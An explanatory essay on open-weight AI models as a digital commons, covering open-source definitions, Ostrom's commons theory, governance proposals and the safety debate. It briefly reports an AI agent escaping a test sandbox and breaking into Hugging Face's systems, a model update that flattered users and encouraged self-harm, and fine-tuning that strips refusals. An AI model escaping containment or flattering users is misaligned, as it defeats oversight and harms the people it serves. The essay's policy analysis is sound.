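# Open-Source AI as a Digital Commons and the Safety Debate over Open-Weight Models

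## What open AI models are, and what makes a resource a commons

Open AI models are models that their developers publish for other people to download, run and change. Some supporters want to treat them as a digital commons, meaning digital resources that people share, maintain and govern collectively, as volunteers do with Wikipedia. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, and Open Future, a European think tank, argue for this. Many AI safety researchers object that nobody can recall a capable model once its files are public, and that anyone who has the files can remove its safeguards. Both "open" and "commons" have several meanings, and some of the disagreement depends on which meaning people intend.

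### Weights, services and downloads

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a program runs huge quantities of text or images through a network of calculations and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes weights as "the set of learned parameters that overlay the model architecture", where the architecture is the layout of the calculations. Anyone with the weights, the architecture and some code for running them has a working model.

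Most people never handle a model's weights. They type into a website, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the company's computers run the model and return an answer. According to aicentral's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, the weights of closed models such as Claude never leave the provider's servers. The company can therefore see each request, refuse some of them, close an account, or replace the model with a newer one overnight. It has no such control over a copy that someone has downloaded. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), users can then run the model on their own machines, paying only for hardware and electricity, or choose an outside firm to host it.

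Users can also fine-tune an open model, which means training it further to change how it behaves. They start from the finished weights, train the model on a fairly small set of new examples, and save the adjusted weights as a new version. A hospital could do this with its own records without sending them to anyone. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of closed models, but on their own servers and under their own rules.

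### Open-weight and open-source

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, regardless of what else its developer withholds. Open-source AI must meet a much stricter standard. Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition, released in 2024, requires that anyone be free to use a system for any purpose and to study, modify and share it without asking permission.

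Those freedoms mean little unless people get the system in a form they can work on. For ordinary software that form is the source code, the text programmers actually edit. For a machine-learning system the definition requires three things:

- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system;
- the complete code for preparing the data, training the model and running it;
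- the parameters, including the weights.

Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, a developer who wants to call a model's weights "open source" must also release the code used to produce them and information about the training data. Releasing the weights alone does not qualify, even under a permissive licence.

The first requirement is contested because it asks for information about the training data but not always for the data itself. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data by what the law allows. Developers must share data that anyone may copy and pass on, and say where to find data that is public or for sale. They must describe data they cannot lawfully share, such as patient records, in enough detail that another hospital could assemble a dataset with the same structure. The Open Source Initiative argues that many laws permit training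 on material but not redistributing it, so a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Critics want all the data for the sake of reproducibility and security, and under the compromise outsiders can't check a description against data they can't see. Mozilla's *Celebrating an important step forward for open source AI* endorsed the definition in 2024 while accepting that some people would reject its handling of training data. In November 2026 the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* announced a series of meetings on the definition's future.

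Access to more than a model's weights lets researchers study how it learns. Researchers working with Olmo, a language model from the nonprofit institute Ai2, inserted new facts into its training data and then watched the model memorise or forget them. The Open Source Initiative notes that they needed the full dataset and the saved intermediate versions of the model. With the weights alone, they could have seen only the end state.

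The definition deliberately omits two matters that affect any attempt to govern a model. It sets no conditions on safety, which the Open Source Initiative calls "a separate conversation", and because its first freedom covers every purpose, a licence that banned dangerous uses would not meet the definition. It also leaves open whether copyright covers weights, so how far a copyright licence can bind people who copy a model is unsettled.

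Neither label fully describes how developers release their models. RedMonk (2026), an industry analyst firm, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot released its K2 model with open weights, then put a more restrictive licence on its successor, K3. Alibaba moved in the opposite direction with Qwen 3.8-Max, but only partly. It released a small version under a standard open-source software licence but placed commercial restrictions on the much larger one.

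### Openness in parts

In February 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 researchers, company founders and campaigners. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), which reports the result, divides a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others adapt, into datasets, code and weights, and then divides each of those again. The datasets include the bulk text for initial training, the examples for fine-tuning, the records of which answers people preferred, and the test questions. The weights include the base model, snapshots from partway through training, adapted versions and compressed ones. A developer can publish any of these and withhold the rest.

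Documentation, licensing and safeguards form a separate category of attributes that can apply to any component. The wider system around the model includes the user interface, content filters, usage logs and chips. François and colleagues published a revised version, *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, in *Communications of the ACM* in 2026. They deliberately give no fixed list of what a model must publish to count as open. Mark Surman, a co-author, explains in Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* that the framework treats openness as a gradient, so a system can have open weights but closed data.

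This framework can be used alongside the Open Source Initiative's yes-or-no test because the two serve different purposes. The test determines who may use the "open source" label, which helps regulators and anyone trying to stop companies from passing off restricted models as open source ("openwashing"). The framework describes what a developer has released. The European Open Source AI Index also takes this descriptive approach, assessing models item by item on things like training data, training code, documentation and licence. As of August 2026, the first models on its list were YuLan-Mini, the Swiss model Apertus, BLOOMZ and OLMo, none of which came from the big commercial laboratories.

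The framework also includes the claim that safety depends on the whole system and its setting, so nobody can judge it from the model alone. That seems right for a hosted service. When the model can be downloaded, the claim can support either side of the safety debate, because whoever downloads the weights also decides which filters, if any, to put around them.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's AI definition asks for. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, has described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But this finding is easier to believe because it reflects poorly on the open models Mozilla advocates for. The list of criteria printed with it is the Initiative's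 older ten-point definition for software, which has no rule about training data, so the count is evidence about one missing item rather than a full audit. The finding also doesn't rule out complete releases. Krikorian's introduction praises a Swiss public consortium for publishing weights, data and training code, and volunteers who tested the AI definition before its launch found five models that passed, including Olmo and Google's T5.

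Complete releases exist, but most people don't use them. Mozilla reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, had open weights. When politicians or journalists argue about powerful "open-source AI", they nearly always mean open-weight models.

### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

The best-known argument about commons comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968). In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, he describes a herder deciding whether to add one more animal to a shared pasture. The herder keeps all the proceeds, a gain of nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of the −1 from the extra grazing because the harm is spread across everyone who uses the pasture.

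A made-up example shows why this ends badly. Ten herders share a field. Adding a cow earns its owner 100 but causes 150 in damage, because every other animal has a little less to eat. The herders share the damage equally, at 15 each, so the owner gains 85 while the other nine lose 135 between them, a net loss of 50 for the group.

But the same calculation applies to all ten herders. If each adds a cow, each gains 100 but loses 150 (15 for each of the ten cows), and so ends up 50 worse off than if nobody had added one. A herder who holds back while the other nine add cows does even worse, losing 135. In general, with *n* herders, a gain of *g* per cow and total damage of *d* per cow, adding a cow benefits the herder whenever *g* is greater than *d*/*n* and hurts the group whenever *d* is greater than *g*. Both are true when *d* is between *g* and *n* times *g*, here between 100 and 1,000,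 and the range widens as the number of herders grows.

Hardin's readers tended to conclude that either the field must be divided into private plots or the state must limit its use. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2009, thought this confused open-access resources with governed commons. Hardin's field is an open-access resource, which anyone may use under few or no rules. (Open Future calls the digital kind an "open access commons".) A governed commons is a shared resource whose community sets and enforces rules for its use and upkeep. Garrido-Merchán (2026) recounts in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that Ostrom found real pastures, fisheries, forests and irrigation systems are mostly governed commons, and that some have lasted for centuries.

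Ostrom's *Reformulating the Commons* accepts that users can harvest a renewable resource until they destroy it, but rules can change their incentives. If the ten herders agree on a fine of 100 for each extra cow and someone watches the field, the owner's gain of 85 becomes a loss of 15. Ostrom's *Beyond Markets and States* describes experiments in which isolated, anonymous participants took too much from a shared pool. When the experimenters let them talk, they took less and earned more, even though standard game theory predicts that talk without enforcement changes nothing. Hardin later partly conceded the point in an encyclopedia entry, Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons*, which says that an "unmanaged" commons ends in ruin, a narrower claim than the one most people remember.

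From the cases that lasted, Ostrom drew eight design principles. In plain words:

1. Everyone knows what the resource is and who may use it.
2. The rules on taking suit local conditions, and they match what users have to put in.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors check on the resource and its users, and they answer to the users or are users themselves.
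5. Penalties for breaking the rules fit the seriousness of the offence, starting small.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. Outside governments don't challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. In a large system, users organise in layers, with small groups inside bigger ones.

In field studies, long-lived commons tend to have these principles and failed ones tend to lack them, but the principles do not guarantee that a commons will last. The first principle also assumes that a community can control who uses the resource, which is hard when the resource is a file anyone can copy.

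### Why a file nobody can use up might still be a commons

A common-pool resource, in Ostrom's sense, is costly to keep people away from, and whatever one person takes from it is gone for everyone else. Published model weights have only the first property. The ten-thousandth person to download a model gets the same files as the first and leaves just as much for others, so there is no overuse to prevent and nothing to ration. In this respect, a model more closely resembles a lighthouse beam, which many ships can use without diminishing it, than a shared pasture.

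Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom argued in 2007 that knowledge can be a commons. As Garrido-Merchán explains their reasoning, the information may be inexhaustible, but the work and equipment behind it are not. Somebody has to host a dataset, correct it, document it, track its origins and defend its licence. Time or server space used for one of these jobs is not available for another.

The pasture arithmetic applies here with the signs reversed, so a shared dataset fails through neglect instead of overuse. Suppose that cleaning the errors out of a dataset takes work worth 100 and benefits each of its ten users by 15, or 150 in total. A user who does the work alone ends up 85 behind, so everyone waits for somebody else to do it, and a job that was worth doing never gets done.

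Models need this kind of care too. Tan and Vincent (2025) call weights "inert" on their own because they need computers to run on, fine-tuning, adaptation to local languages, tools and interfaces to be useful. They add that the expense of training large models makes it uncertain how long new open ones will keep being released. Of some 1,400 respondents to Mozilla's 2026 developer survey, 27% named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge and 24% named maintenance and updates. Mozilla also found that open models reach production use 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which it attributes more to poor tooling than to poor models.

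All this supports Hess and Ostrom on upkeep, but it offers less support on controlling use, the other half of what a governed commons does. Someone who downloads a model and never contributes takes nothing from other users, so scarcity gives the community a reason to share out the work but hardly any reason to decide who gets a copy. Garrido-Merchán wants to extend Ostrom's scheme to data, models, computing power and the energy behind them, but calls the idea that it will carry over a "wager".

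## The case for governing open models and datasets as a commons

Copying a file doesn't use it up, so scarcity gives a community little reason to decide who may copy it. Open Future found another reason in the case of a photograph collection, where strangers could use copies in ways that harmed the people pictured.

Creative Commons, a nonprofit, introduced its licences in 2002 to let authors give everyone advance permission to copy their work, sometimes on conditions such as crediting the author or not using the work commercially. The photo-sharing site Flickr adopted the licences early, and by 2014 its users had applied them to almost 400 million photographs. That year, researchers from Yahoo Labs, Snapchat, a US national laboratory and In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves American intelligence agencies, gathered a quarter of these photographs into YFCC100M, a dataset for teaching computers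 to interpret images. Other researchers made smaller datasets from it, including MegaFace, which contained 3 million of the photographs and became a standard resource for training and testing face recognition. In 2019 the researcher Adam Harvey drew public attention to MegaFace as a collection of people's pictures used without their consent.

*AI_Commons* (Tarkowski and Warso, 2023), by two directors of Open Future, traces how the pictures were shared and used. Photographers chose licences written by Creative Commons, and Flickr hosted their pictures. Researchers compiled the dataset, developers trained models on it, and some of those models were used in surveillance and military projects. Anyone involved could have asked about the people in the pictures, but everyone could assume that was someone else's job. When Tarkowski and Warso surveyed people who share photographs online, the respondents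 weren't sure whom to hold responsible either. At a workshop in San Francisco, someone asked who had dropped the ball, and the answer was "Everyone did." Tarkowski and Warso call this lack of clear responsibility a "governance vacuum".

Stricter use of copyright would not have filled this gap. The photographer holds the copyright, while the harm falls on the person photographed, and it is often wrong to assume that the photographer got that person's permission. Harvey found breaches of the licences, including missing credits and commercial use of pictures licensed only for non-commercial use. Some of the experts Tarkowski and Warso interviewed thought these breaches might not matter in law, because American fair use or the European exceptions for data mining could cover the copying.

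Tarkowski and Warso therefore distinguish two ways of governing shared material. In an "open access commons", the licence sets the only rules. A "strong commons" has additional rules, such as conditions on who gets access and for what purpose, privacy protections, research ethics and community norms. They report broad agreement among the people they consulted that AI training datasets need a strong commons, though most of those people already worked on openness and its problems.

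The case also shows how much timing matters. Copies of MegaFace and datasets derived from it remained a problem even after its creators withdrew it. Tarkowski and Warso concluded that building new, well-governed datasets mattered more than policing the old ones.

### The Paradox of Open and six principles

Tarkowski and his colleague Paul Keller had already described the wider problem in 2020 as the "Paradox of Open", in which sharing a resource freely can weaken concentrated power but can also strengthen it. Everyone gets the resource on the same terms, but what they can do with it depends on what else they own. A free collection of text large enough to train a language model is far more useful to a company with a data centre than to a volunteer with a laptop.

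Tarkowski and Warso (2024), in *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI*, turned this diagnosis into six principles. They were responding to two complaints that seem to pull in opposite directions: public-interest developers have too little good data, and companies have exploited or mishandled much of the data that people do share. In shortened form, with some of the white paper's examples, the principles are:

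1. Share as much as possible, with the restrictions that people's interests require. Findata, the Finnish health data authority, gives researchers with a permit access to aggregated health data inside a secure computing environment.
2. Document the data. The nonprofit EleutherAI published the Pile, a huge text collection, with a datasheet covering its contents, purpose and funding.
3. Respect the decisions of the people who supplied the data or made the works. Somebody may agree to one use and refuse another, although the law sometimes lets researchers proceed without consent.
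4. Protect the commons, by treating workers and volunteers fairly and getting those who profit to give something back. Wikimedia Enterprise charges big commercial users for a dedicated feed of Wikipedia's content.
5. Keep up the quality, which includes looking for bias and illegal material and separating human writing from AI output.
6. Set up a trusted institution and involve the community. Te Hiku Media, a Māori nonprofit, collected voice recordings from speakers of the language and wrote its own licence to keep control of them in the community.

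The fourth and sixth principles are close to Ostrom's, although Tarkowski and Warso say less than she did about penalties. Their trusted institution monitors how people use a dataset and enforces its licence, but they don't say what should happen to somebody who breaks the terms and keeps the files.

The white paper also sorts datasets by whether they contain personal data and whether users must identify themselves and request access first.

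| | Open | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of donated voice recordings | UK Biobank, which supplies biomedical data for health research |
| Non-personal data | Wikipedia and its sister projects | HathiTrust, which lets researchers analyse digitised library books by computer |

How openly a dataset can be shared depends on consent and copyright as well as sensitivity. A voice recording is personal, but Common Voice can publish its recordings because people donated them for that purpose. The library books contain no private records, but copyright restricts access to many of them. All four examples are datasets, each backed by an institution that was operating before anyone thought of training a chatbot on its contents. They show that the approach can work for data, but they are weaker evidence about models, which the white paper mostly does not address.

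### What the work with the Open Source Initiative added

The Open Source Initiative's AI definition requires developers to describe their training data, but a definition cannot create data that people may lawfully and fairly use. In October 2024, the Initiative and Open Future held a workshop in Paris on the shortage of such data. *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Tarkowski, 2025) reports the result.

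The paper replaces the choice between open and closed data with four categories. Open data, such as OpenStreetMap's, comes with permission to reuse it. Anyone can see public data, such as the web pages that the nonprofit Common Crawl collects, but it may not come with that permission. Obtainable data requires a deal, a subscription or somebody's approval. Unshareable data is confidential or illegal to pass on. A governed commons could hold material from several of these categories under different conditions, so Tarkowski argues that restrictions can increase the total amount shared. For example, a hospital that would never publish its records might still let approved researchers use them.

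Tarkowski also wants to involve more people than AI developers. Developers tend to treat any text as raw material to split into tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The librarians, archivists and language communities who look after the text have other purposes for it, and developers need their cooperation to get anything that is not already on the web. Much of the paper's work programme follows from this: better data preparation, ways for owners to state which uses they accept, institutions to look after collections, and payment or some other return to contributors. The remaining two areas are environmental impact and public policy.

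Contributors have started to withdraw. The paper cites a study by the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that audits training data, which found a sharp rise in websites using robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors, to turn away AI companies' crawlers. This is a version of the overuse problem in Hardin's pasture, because scraping a web page leaves it intact but can make its owner less willing to publish another. It strengthens Open Future's case for rules on use, since an unlimited right to copy may reduce the amount of material available.

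Tarkowski acknowledges several difficulties. Of the many kinds of data trust and data cooperative that people have proposed, few are in operation and fewer still have grown large. A "fine line" separates a gated commons from ordinary private ownership. If many people opt out of a dataset, those who remain may no longer represent the population. Copyleft licences, which require anyone who shares an altered version to do so under the same terms, may not bind a company that has turned the licensed material into model weights. And a community that closes its data to keep out free riders may leave everyone, itself included, with less open AI to use.

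### Governance instead of a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Tarkowski replied in Open Future's *AI is already out there. We need commons-based governance, not a moratorium* (2023). He argued that the letter focused on speculative disasters, while the harms of AI were often "much more mundane" and came from systems already in use, which a pause on future training would not affect. In his view, social harms are solved by governing a technology democratically, not by containing it, so anyone worried about safety should want outsiders to be able to examine models, datasets and the other parts of AI systems.

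For MegaFace this is clearly right, since no pause on large language models would have helped the people in those photographs. It is less convincing as an answer to the letter's worry. Outsiders who examine a model may find that it is dangerous, and Tarkowski does not say in his short reply who could then keep it from spreading. His contrast between speculative and real risks is also weaker now. Artifacts' *Open it up*, a newsletter interview with Mozilla's Raffi Krikorian from the summer of 2026, opens with OpenAI's disclosure that one of its agents had escaped a restricted test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The incident shows that the pause letter's subject was more than speculation, though it is not an argument against openness, because OpenAI keeps its best models closed.

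### Mozilla's case

Mozilla's 2023 *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, eventually signed by more than 1,800 people, accepts that malicious or careless people can misuse open models. But it argues that proprietary technology has the same problem, and that public access and scrutiny have repeatedly made technology safer. The statement calls openness "an antidote, not a poison" because it lets independent researchers study the risks, helps regulators monitor large systems, and makes it easier for responsible newcomers to enter the field.

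The statement gives no example of scrutiny making an AI model safer, so readers have to extrapolate from other technologies. Its signatories also had different stakes. Jimmy Wales of Wikipedia, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Open Future's Keller signed it, but so did people from Meta, the French model developer Mistral and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which all stood to gain from lighter rules on open models. The statement acknowledges that its signatories disagreed about how developers should release and manage open models.

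Mozilla's other argument is about power. The organisation was founded when one company looked likely to control how people reached the web, and Krikorian describes the contest over AI as a sequel. In an essay for the American research institute AI Now, Udbhav Tiwari describes a few large companies as gatekeepers that restrict access to models, datasets and tools through licences and high prices. Surman (2026), in *Mozilla President*, adds that governments can also block access. When the US government suspended access to Mythos, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, other countries saw that a foreign government could cut them off from technology they depended on.

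Nobody can recall a released model that is running on a ministry's own servers. This alarms safety researchers, but it is why the ministry would want such a model. No release policy can fully satisfy both sides, because a rule that let a regulator switch off dangerous copies would also let it switch off copies it found inconvenient.

Krikorian's favourite comparison for open models is Linux, the free operating system that Google adapted into Android and Samsung puts on televisions. Krikorian told Artifacts that open models could become a similar free layer, good enough for perhaps 80% of uses, on which companies and governments would build products and adapt them to local cultures. The comparison works well for building on open models but less well for maintaining them. A programmer who fixes a fault in Linux can offer the fix to everyone, and Linux's copyleft licence requires companies that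 distribute altered versions to provide the source code. A hospital's fine-tuned model does not merge back into the original in this way, and only organisations with a great deal of computing power can train a successor.

Owning the weights also doesn't reveal everything that shapes a chatbot's answers. Krikorian worries about chatbots that recommend products because a sponsor paid, and wants AI that users can inspect. A reader commenting under the interview objected that sponsored links almost always come from the instructions, search tools and ranking software around the model, rather than from the weights. A company can publish the weights while keeping all of that software and those instructions private.

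### A third of the use and 4% of the revenue

In the summer of 2026, Mozilla reported that open models account for about a third of the AI use it could measure but earn 4% of the revenue. Mozilla concluded that the people who make these models are not receiving the value the models create.

Krikorian explained that the first figure is only a share of traffic through the routing service OpenRouter. It excludes people who use ChatGPT directly or run a model on their own machine. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), citing the same Mozilla research, puts the share at 20% of tokens.

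If the usage and revenue figures describe the same market, open models with a third of the use and 4% of the revenue earn one-twelfth as much per token as closed ones. With a fifth of the use, they earn one-sixth as much. Much of the missing revenue is therefore money that users have saved, which is what Mozilla wants. But this leaves less money for maintenance and for the next model, so the upkeep problem that Hess and Ostrom identified in shared knowledge applies here too.

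Wide use of open models has not spread power very widely either. The Open Source Initiative notes that about 200 models, or 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads. Chinese companies built seven of the eight open-weight models in OpenRouter's top ten in August 2026, according to Mozilla. Krikorian calls this a concentration risk, as he does American dominance of closed models. That month, the Chinese company DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, the first such increase for an open model in Mozilla's data. Unlike with a closed model, customers can move the weights to another host, but they will still depend on DeepSeek for the next version.

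### Where the two groups part

Mozilla and Open Future are allies and often work together, but they differ over whom they aim to protect. Open Future is concerned first with the people who contribute to a shared resource, or who appear in it without having been asked, so it is willing to put conditions on access. Mozilla puts the technology's users first. It advises them to "be owners, not renters", and most of its practical proposals would make open models easier to run.

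For the same reason, Mozilla says less about collective rules. Krikorian would rather have developers build open guardrails and detection tools together than have governments ban open models, because a ban would leave law-abiding people ignorant of a technology that criminals kept using. On Mozilla's blog in August 2026, Surman asked where guardrails should be placed and who should help set them. Open Future answers both questions for datasets with stewards and communities. Neither group has an equally detailed answer for the weights of a powerful model.

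### The objection that openness serves big companies

Widder, West and Whittaker (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, challenge the assumption that open AI disperses power. A developer with a fully open model still needs huge computing resources, which only large companies have, to build a rival or serve the model to millions of people. A company that publishes a model or a programming tool can set the standard for everyone else. Outsiders learn its methods, build things that work with its products and fix its mistakes without pay. Companies can also point to their openness when legislators propose to regulate them.

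A later version, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, argues more broadly that powerful interests try to shape policy by claiming either that openness serves democracy or that it threatens safety. The legal scholars Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) likewise argue that openness makes independent oversight possible and that technology giants can use it to entrench themselves.

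Open Future conceded nearly all of this. In *Open Source, AI and the Paradox of Open* (2023), Warso and Keller saw the objection as an example of their own paradox. They replied that any alternative to the dominant companies would still have to be open, but that openness was not enough. They called for publicly funded computing power, so that researchers would not have to depend on the industry's generosity, and for data commons whose commercial users give something back. After a discussion with the critics, Open Future also used *AI and the Commons* (2024) to accuse Meta and the Emirati developer of Falcon 180B of presenting proprietary models as open.

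The reply works as a defence of openness, and Widder and colleagues themselves grant that the most open systems allow some auditing and let others build on them. But it makes the case for an AI commons depend on the public computers and the governed datasets. If these are never built, Open Future itself predicts that open releases will mainly benefit whoever already has the most hardware.

### Europe funds the code

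Governments have begun to pay for part of this programme. In June 2026 the European Commission announced its Tech Sovereignty Package, a set of proposed laws and plans to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology, which included an Open Source Strategy. Surman applauded its support for open-source alternatives in AI and in government purchasing. In Open Future's more guarded *Beyond Open Source* (2026), Tarkowski and Aditya Singh welcome a proposed scheme to maintain essential open-source software, but warn that companies that profit from the software should still contribute to its upkeep when it receives public money.

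Tarkowski and Singh's main complaint is that the Commission's final strategy covers only code. The Commission had begun with a plan for "Open Digital Ecosystems" and asked for evidence on software, data, design and content. The strategy leaves out Wikimedia, OpenStreetMap and shared scientific datasets, although research and public services rely on them much as they rely on software. "Open source is just a license," Tarkowski and Singh write, and they want governments to treat open source as the starting point for shared stewardship.

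Europe is funding several open models, but their developers have less data than proprietary companies do. Open Future asks the EU to confirm that its copyright exceptions cover training on lawfully accessible material, and to build a European data commons managed by public data labs. Without these measures, Tarkowski and Singh expect Europe to get capable models that depend on data outside European control.

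## The safety case against releasing capable models, and the replies

Europe's funding plans are based on the assumption that publishing a capable model does good, which leaves only the questions of who pays for it and where its data comes from. Many safety researchers disagree, because developers give up so much control over a model once other people have its weights.

### What a developer gives up

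A company that publishes its model's weights can't see what people do with copies on their own machines, as it could if it hosted the model itself. The programs that screen requests for signs of hacking or weapons work are separate from the model, so anyone running a copy can leave them out. Developers also train the model itself to refuse some requests, but anyone with the weights can weaken or remove those refusals by training it further. The company can't cut off users by closing their accounts, and if it takes down the download page, people can still use and share existing copies.

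Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) gave an early full statement of this argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper led from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. They pointed out that a developer cannot undo a release. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and people who exploit a flaw have reason to keep the old one. Safety tests are also less informative for an open model, because a model that behaves well in testing may behave differently after a stranger fine-tunes it.

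Publishing the code of ordinary software usually helps defenders more than attackers, because many people can look for faults and fixes are easy to distribute. Seger and colleagues expected the advantage to shift towards attackers as AI models became more capable. Attackers can disable a model's safeguards and study its weaknesses closely, while defenders need a long time to research flaws and often find them hard to fix.

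They thought open release had done substantial net good so far, and that the models of 2023 were arguably not capable enough to pose the most extreme dangers, such as helping with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. But they expected some future models to be too risky to publish, at least until society had adapted to them.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., March 2026) updates the argument. Seger and a Hugging Face researcher are among its 22 authors, and it credits open weights with spreading power and making independent safety research possible. It illustrates the problem of recall with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the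 same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

Casper and colleagues add that even well-meant fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, so a hospital adapting a model to its records could weaken them by accident. Other people do this on purpose and have published thousands of text models tuned to stop refusing requests. Enough training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them harder. Several parties in different countries may also alter and republish a model in turn, which makes it hard to tell who is responsible for any harm or how widely the model has spread.

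### Who loses access when a company revokes it

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path", partly because nobody can revoke access to it. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, replies that a company's power to revoke access comes from its contracts with customers. That power therefore applies only to customers, and Krikorian says the people Amodei fears were never customers. With two million open models already on Hugging Face, no one can shut them all off at once.

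Anthropic can't cut off someone who is running a DeepSeek model. But an attacker who wants the strongest model has to become a customer of a closed-model company or steal a customer's account. The news site Newsroom America (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk*, reports that the top eight models in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's ranking were all closed. Sometimes the customers themselves need protection. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, the people at risk were its ordinary users, and the company could reach all of them.

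Krikorian also says that the loudest safety arguments arrived around the time models became cheap, though he adds that this isn't evidence of a conspiracy. The timing doesn't fit very well, because Amodei's testimony and Seger and colleagues' paper both date from 2023, and Krikorian himself traces the dispute to that testimony.

His other reply builds on the view, from Mozilla and Columbia's framework, that risk depends on the whole deployed system. One developer can use an open model to build a nurse-advice line, and another can use the same model to build a scam-call operation. The two differ in their harness, the software around the model that determines what it can reach, remember and act on. This is a good reason to regulate the nurse line as a health service instead of regulating the model inside it. The argument doesn't help much with the scammers, who build their own harness and will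 leave out any safeguards that get in their way.

### Free expression and the need for evidence

Seger and colleagues wanted governments to enforce safety measures through liability, licences or fines when the stakes were high enough. In Open Future's *Code is speech, and speech is free* (2023), Zuzanna Warso objected that limits on publishing models would interfere with free expression. The First Amendment protects computer code in the United States, and Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to publish research. Warso argues that the parts of an AI system are also information and deserve similar protection. Her argument would extend protection from code, which people write, to weights, which a training program produces, but this extension is not yet settled law.

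Governments may restrict expression if the restriction is proportionate to its aim. Warso thought a ban on open release would fail this test because the extreme risks were speculative and most misuse did not depend on openness. People had made forbidden pictures with OpenAI's closed DALL-E as well as with open image models. Warso compared an open model to a book on setting up a biology laboratory, which a malicious reader could misuse, but only with expertise and effort.

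Proportionality seems the right test, but its result can change with the evidence. Warso's reply is much stronger against a ban on the models of 2023 than against limits on any model anyone might ever build.

### Marginal risk

The evidence has to concern marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond that of existing tools. Suppose criminals use a newly released model to break into 30 companies a year. The release isn't to blame for all 30, because the criminals would have broken into some of them anyway, and how many depends on what other tools they could have used.

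| What the criminals would otherwise have | Break-ins without the release | Break-ins with it | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older tools only | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| The same model, through a monitored service | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| A rival open model that is nearly as good | 28 | 30 | 2 |

Seger and colleagues compare open release with monitored access, so they would say the release added six break-ins. Krikorian assumes that many open models are already available, in which case the release adds only two. Both figures are correct. A government that could limit all such releases at once should use the figure of six, while a company considering what it would achieve by withholding its own model should use the figure of two.

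Defenders can use the model as well. If they use it to find and fix enough security flaws to prevent 12 of the 30 break-ins, 18 remain, and companies are safer than they were with the older tools alone.

Marginal risk is a flawed guide because the baseline keeps rising. If each new model adds two break-ins a year, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but ten releases add 20 break-ins a year. Hacking ability rose in a similar way in the summer of 2026. According to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model when it came out in June. CAISI then found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was better at building exploits, which are programs or inputs that use a software flaw to break in. By September, CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 first.

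The clearest evidence of actual harm concerns image models. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Closed services also let harmful content through, as Warso said, but offenders seem to prefer models that nobody monitors. The evidence on text models is weaker. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 discovery of text models that people had tuned for malicious tasks. This shows that there is demand for such models, but not how much they help the people who use them.

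### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. It offered the model only to trusted defenders, through the Project Glasswing programme. On 29 September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that a model anyone could download now had similar abilities.

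Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. An analyst at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told the reporters Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, but only the training is part of the weights.

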